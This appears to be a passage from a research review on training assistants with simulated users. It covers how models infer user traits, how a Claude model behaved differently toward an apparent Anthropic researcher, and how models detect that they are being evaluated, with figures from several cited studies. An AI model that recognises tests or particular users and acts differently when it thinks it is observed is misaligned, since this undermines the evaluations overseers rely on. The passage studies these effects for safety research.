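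Shekkizhar and colleagues reply that the chat template alone can't explain the results. The Qwen models share a template, but their rates on the science questions range from 0% to 13.1%. Qwen3.5-27B also still repeated the maths problems when its answer stopped halfway. But models with the same template may have learned different habits for the user's turn, and those habits might be strong enough to persist after an unfinished answer. The researchers regard such habits as part of what they want to measure, and say that their claims concern what models produce, not everything the models know.

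A high score isn't clear evidence of knowledge about people either. The judge accepted a turn in which gpt-oss-120b, playing the user, wrote private reasoning notes about whether a chemical compound was chiral. The notes continued the discussion, but no ordinary user would send them. The test also doesn't count silence as a success, though a person may leave after getting the right answer to a maths problem.

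A more direct test would keep the model in its familiar role as the assistant. Researchers could show it a real conversation, ask whether the person would accept the reply, object or leave, and compare its prediction with what happened. A model that predicted well but wrote poor user turns would know about people but lack practice writing in that format. Researchers could also test whether models that write more genuine follow-ups make better assistants, which nobody has done.

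### Estimates of a user's age, knowledge and mood

Assistants may also estimate characteristics of the particular person they are talking to. A tutor needs to judge how much a pupil knows, and a good answer to a medical question may depend on the user's age. If an assistant learns to make these estimates from simulated conversations, its estimates might be wrong for real users.

Some of the evidence that models represent users' traits comes from simulated conversations. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a simple classifier could reach 92% to 98% without the activations, by counting words and short phrases in the conversations.

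Garg measures what a probe adds by comparing its accuracy $A$ with the accuracy $F$ of the simple classifier:

$$U = \frac{A - F}{1 - F}.$$

A probe with 96% accuracy gets a $U$ of 0.92 if word counts reach only 50%, but 0.2 if they reach 95%, because the words alone then reveal most of the answer. All published accuracies for user traits were within the margin of error of the accuracy of word counts. Garg concludes that these results neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user, because the role-played users were written to reveal the trait.

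The cues also varied with the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the word-count classifier on conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones from Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. Garg didn't test the classifier on real people, who could differ from both models.

*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) has a similar limitation. Its probes identified users' demographic groups from their introductions with 100% accuracy within the first half of each model's layers. Some of the introductions stated the group outright, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the probes would work for users who never mention it.

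Simulated users may make this worse. Kirk and colleagues found that simulated users often recited their own profiles. If one announces that she is a 62-year-old nurse, the assistant can learn to use a stated age. A real nurse might mention only a night shift and a pension, and the assistant would have had little practice at inferring her job and age from those details.

Information about the user can change what an assistant does. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the names, email addresses and professional backgrounds of 280 users, some famous and some invented. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character, Claude expressed 5 percentage points less confidence in its predictions of its own behaviour. It also treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 percentage points less often. Of 24 models from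 six families, 22 expressed lower confidence to her than to ordinary users.

In the main tests, Claude mentioned recognising the user in its reasoning in under 1% of trials. Among the 24 models, GLM-4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so more than 60% of the time. The newest GPT and Claude models did so less than 3% of the time, but the user's identity still affected their behaviour. Zhong and colleagues warn that tests with invented names may miss behaviour that depends on who the user is. Training with invented users could fail to change that behaviour for the same reason, although they didn't study training. The average effects they found were small, and the prompts stated the user's identity, so the models didn't have to infer it.

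No published study appears to have trained an assistant with simulated users and then checked its internal estimates of real users' age, knowledge or mood. Suh and colleagues have released their trained assistants, which others could use for this test. If the estimates carry over to real users, a probe fitted to activations from simulated conversations should work equally well on real ones. Researchers would first need to measure how well the wording alone predicts these traits.

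### Whether assistants suspect that their users are simulated

An assistant might also learn that the users in its training aren't people, because simulated users often differ detectably from real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* reports that a simple linear classifier separated real users from simulated ones with 90.9% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator. In *TRACER* (2026), people who saw two conversations side by side could tell a real user from a general-purpose model in over 98% of cases. They were right only 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, when the simulator was a 7-billion-parameter model trained to simulate users.

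*Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) found that models could often identify the family of the model they were talking to, most reliably when it was their own. They also adapted to it, for example by adjusting their answers to suit a known judge. An assistant would therefore be well placed to notice if its simulated user were a copy of itself.

Models' suspicion that a whole situation is artificial is well documented. Nadeau, in *AI pulls back the curtain*, calls a model's unprompted remark that its input is artificial a "simulation observation" and describes such remarks as commonplace. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. Training can increase this awareness. OpenAI found that the share of alignment tests in which its o3 model reasoned that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stretch of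 reinforcement learning that included no alignment tests.

The best measurements come from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They gave GPT-5.2 whole conversations and asked it whether each was an evaluation or ordinary use.

| Source of the conversation | Classified as an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Real use of ChatGPT | 5.38% |
| Real conversations with a newly generated last reply | 5.12% |
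| Traditional tests | 98.9–100% |

The model's explanations suggest that it relied on obvious features of the tests, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file with a particular name. Its mistakes in real use mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. When answering real users, GPT-5.2 reasoned unprompted that it might be in an alignment test in only 0.018% of cases.

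These results measure suspicion of a test, which differs from suspicion of the user because a real person can give a model an exam question and a simulated customer can make an ordinary request. Williams and colleagues had no condition with simulated users. It would be easy to add one by having a simulator continue the same real conversations and having the detector judge both versions. Without such a comparison, it is unknown whether assistants suspect their simulated users in particular, and whether training with them makes this more likely.

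If assistants did distinguish simulated users from people, training could change how they respond to simulated users without changing how they respond to people. Suh and colleagues' role-play result roughly fits this pattern, since that assistant gained 20 points with its own simulator and nothing with people. But a 3-billion-parameter model could produce this result by learning replies that suit polished, cooperative messages, without representing their writer as artificial.

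Researchers could rewrite real people's requests in the simulator's style, keeping the content the same, to test whether the style alone triggers the trained behaviour. If it does, an assistant could score well throughout training but still treat most real users much as it did before.
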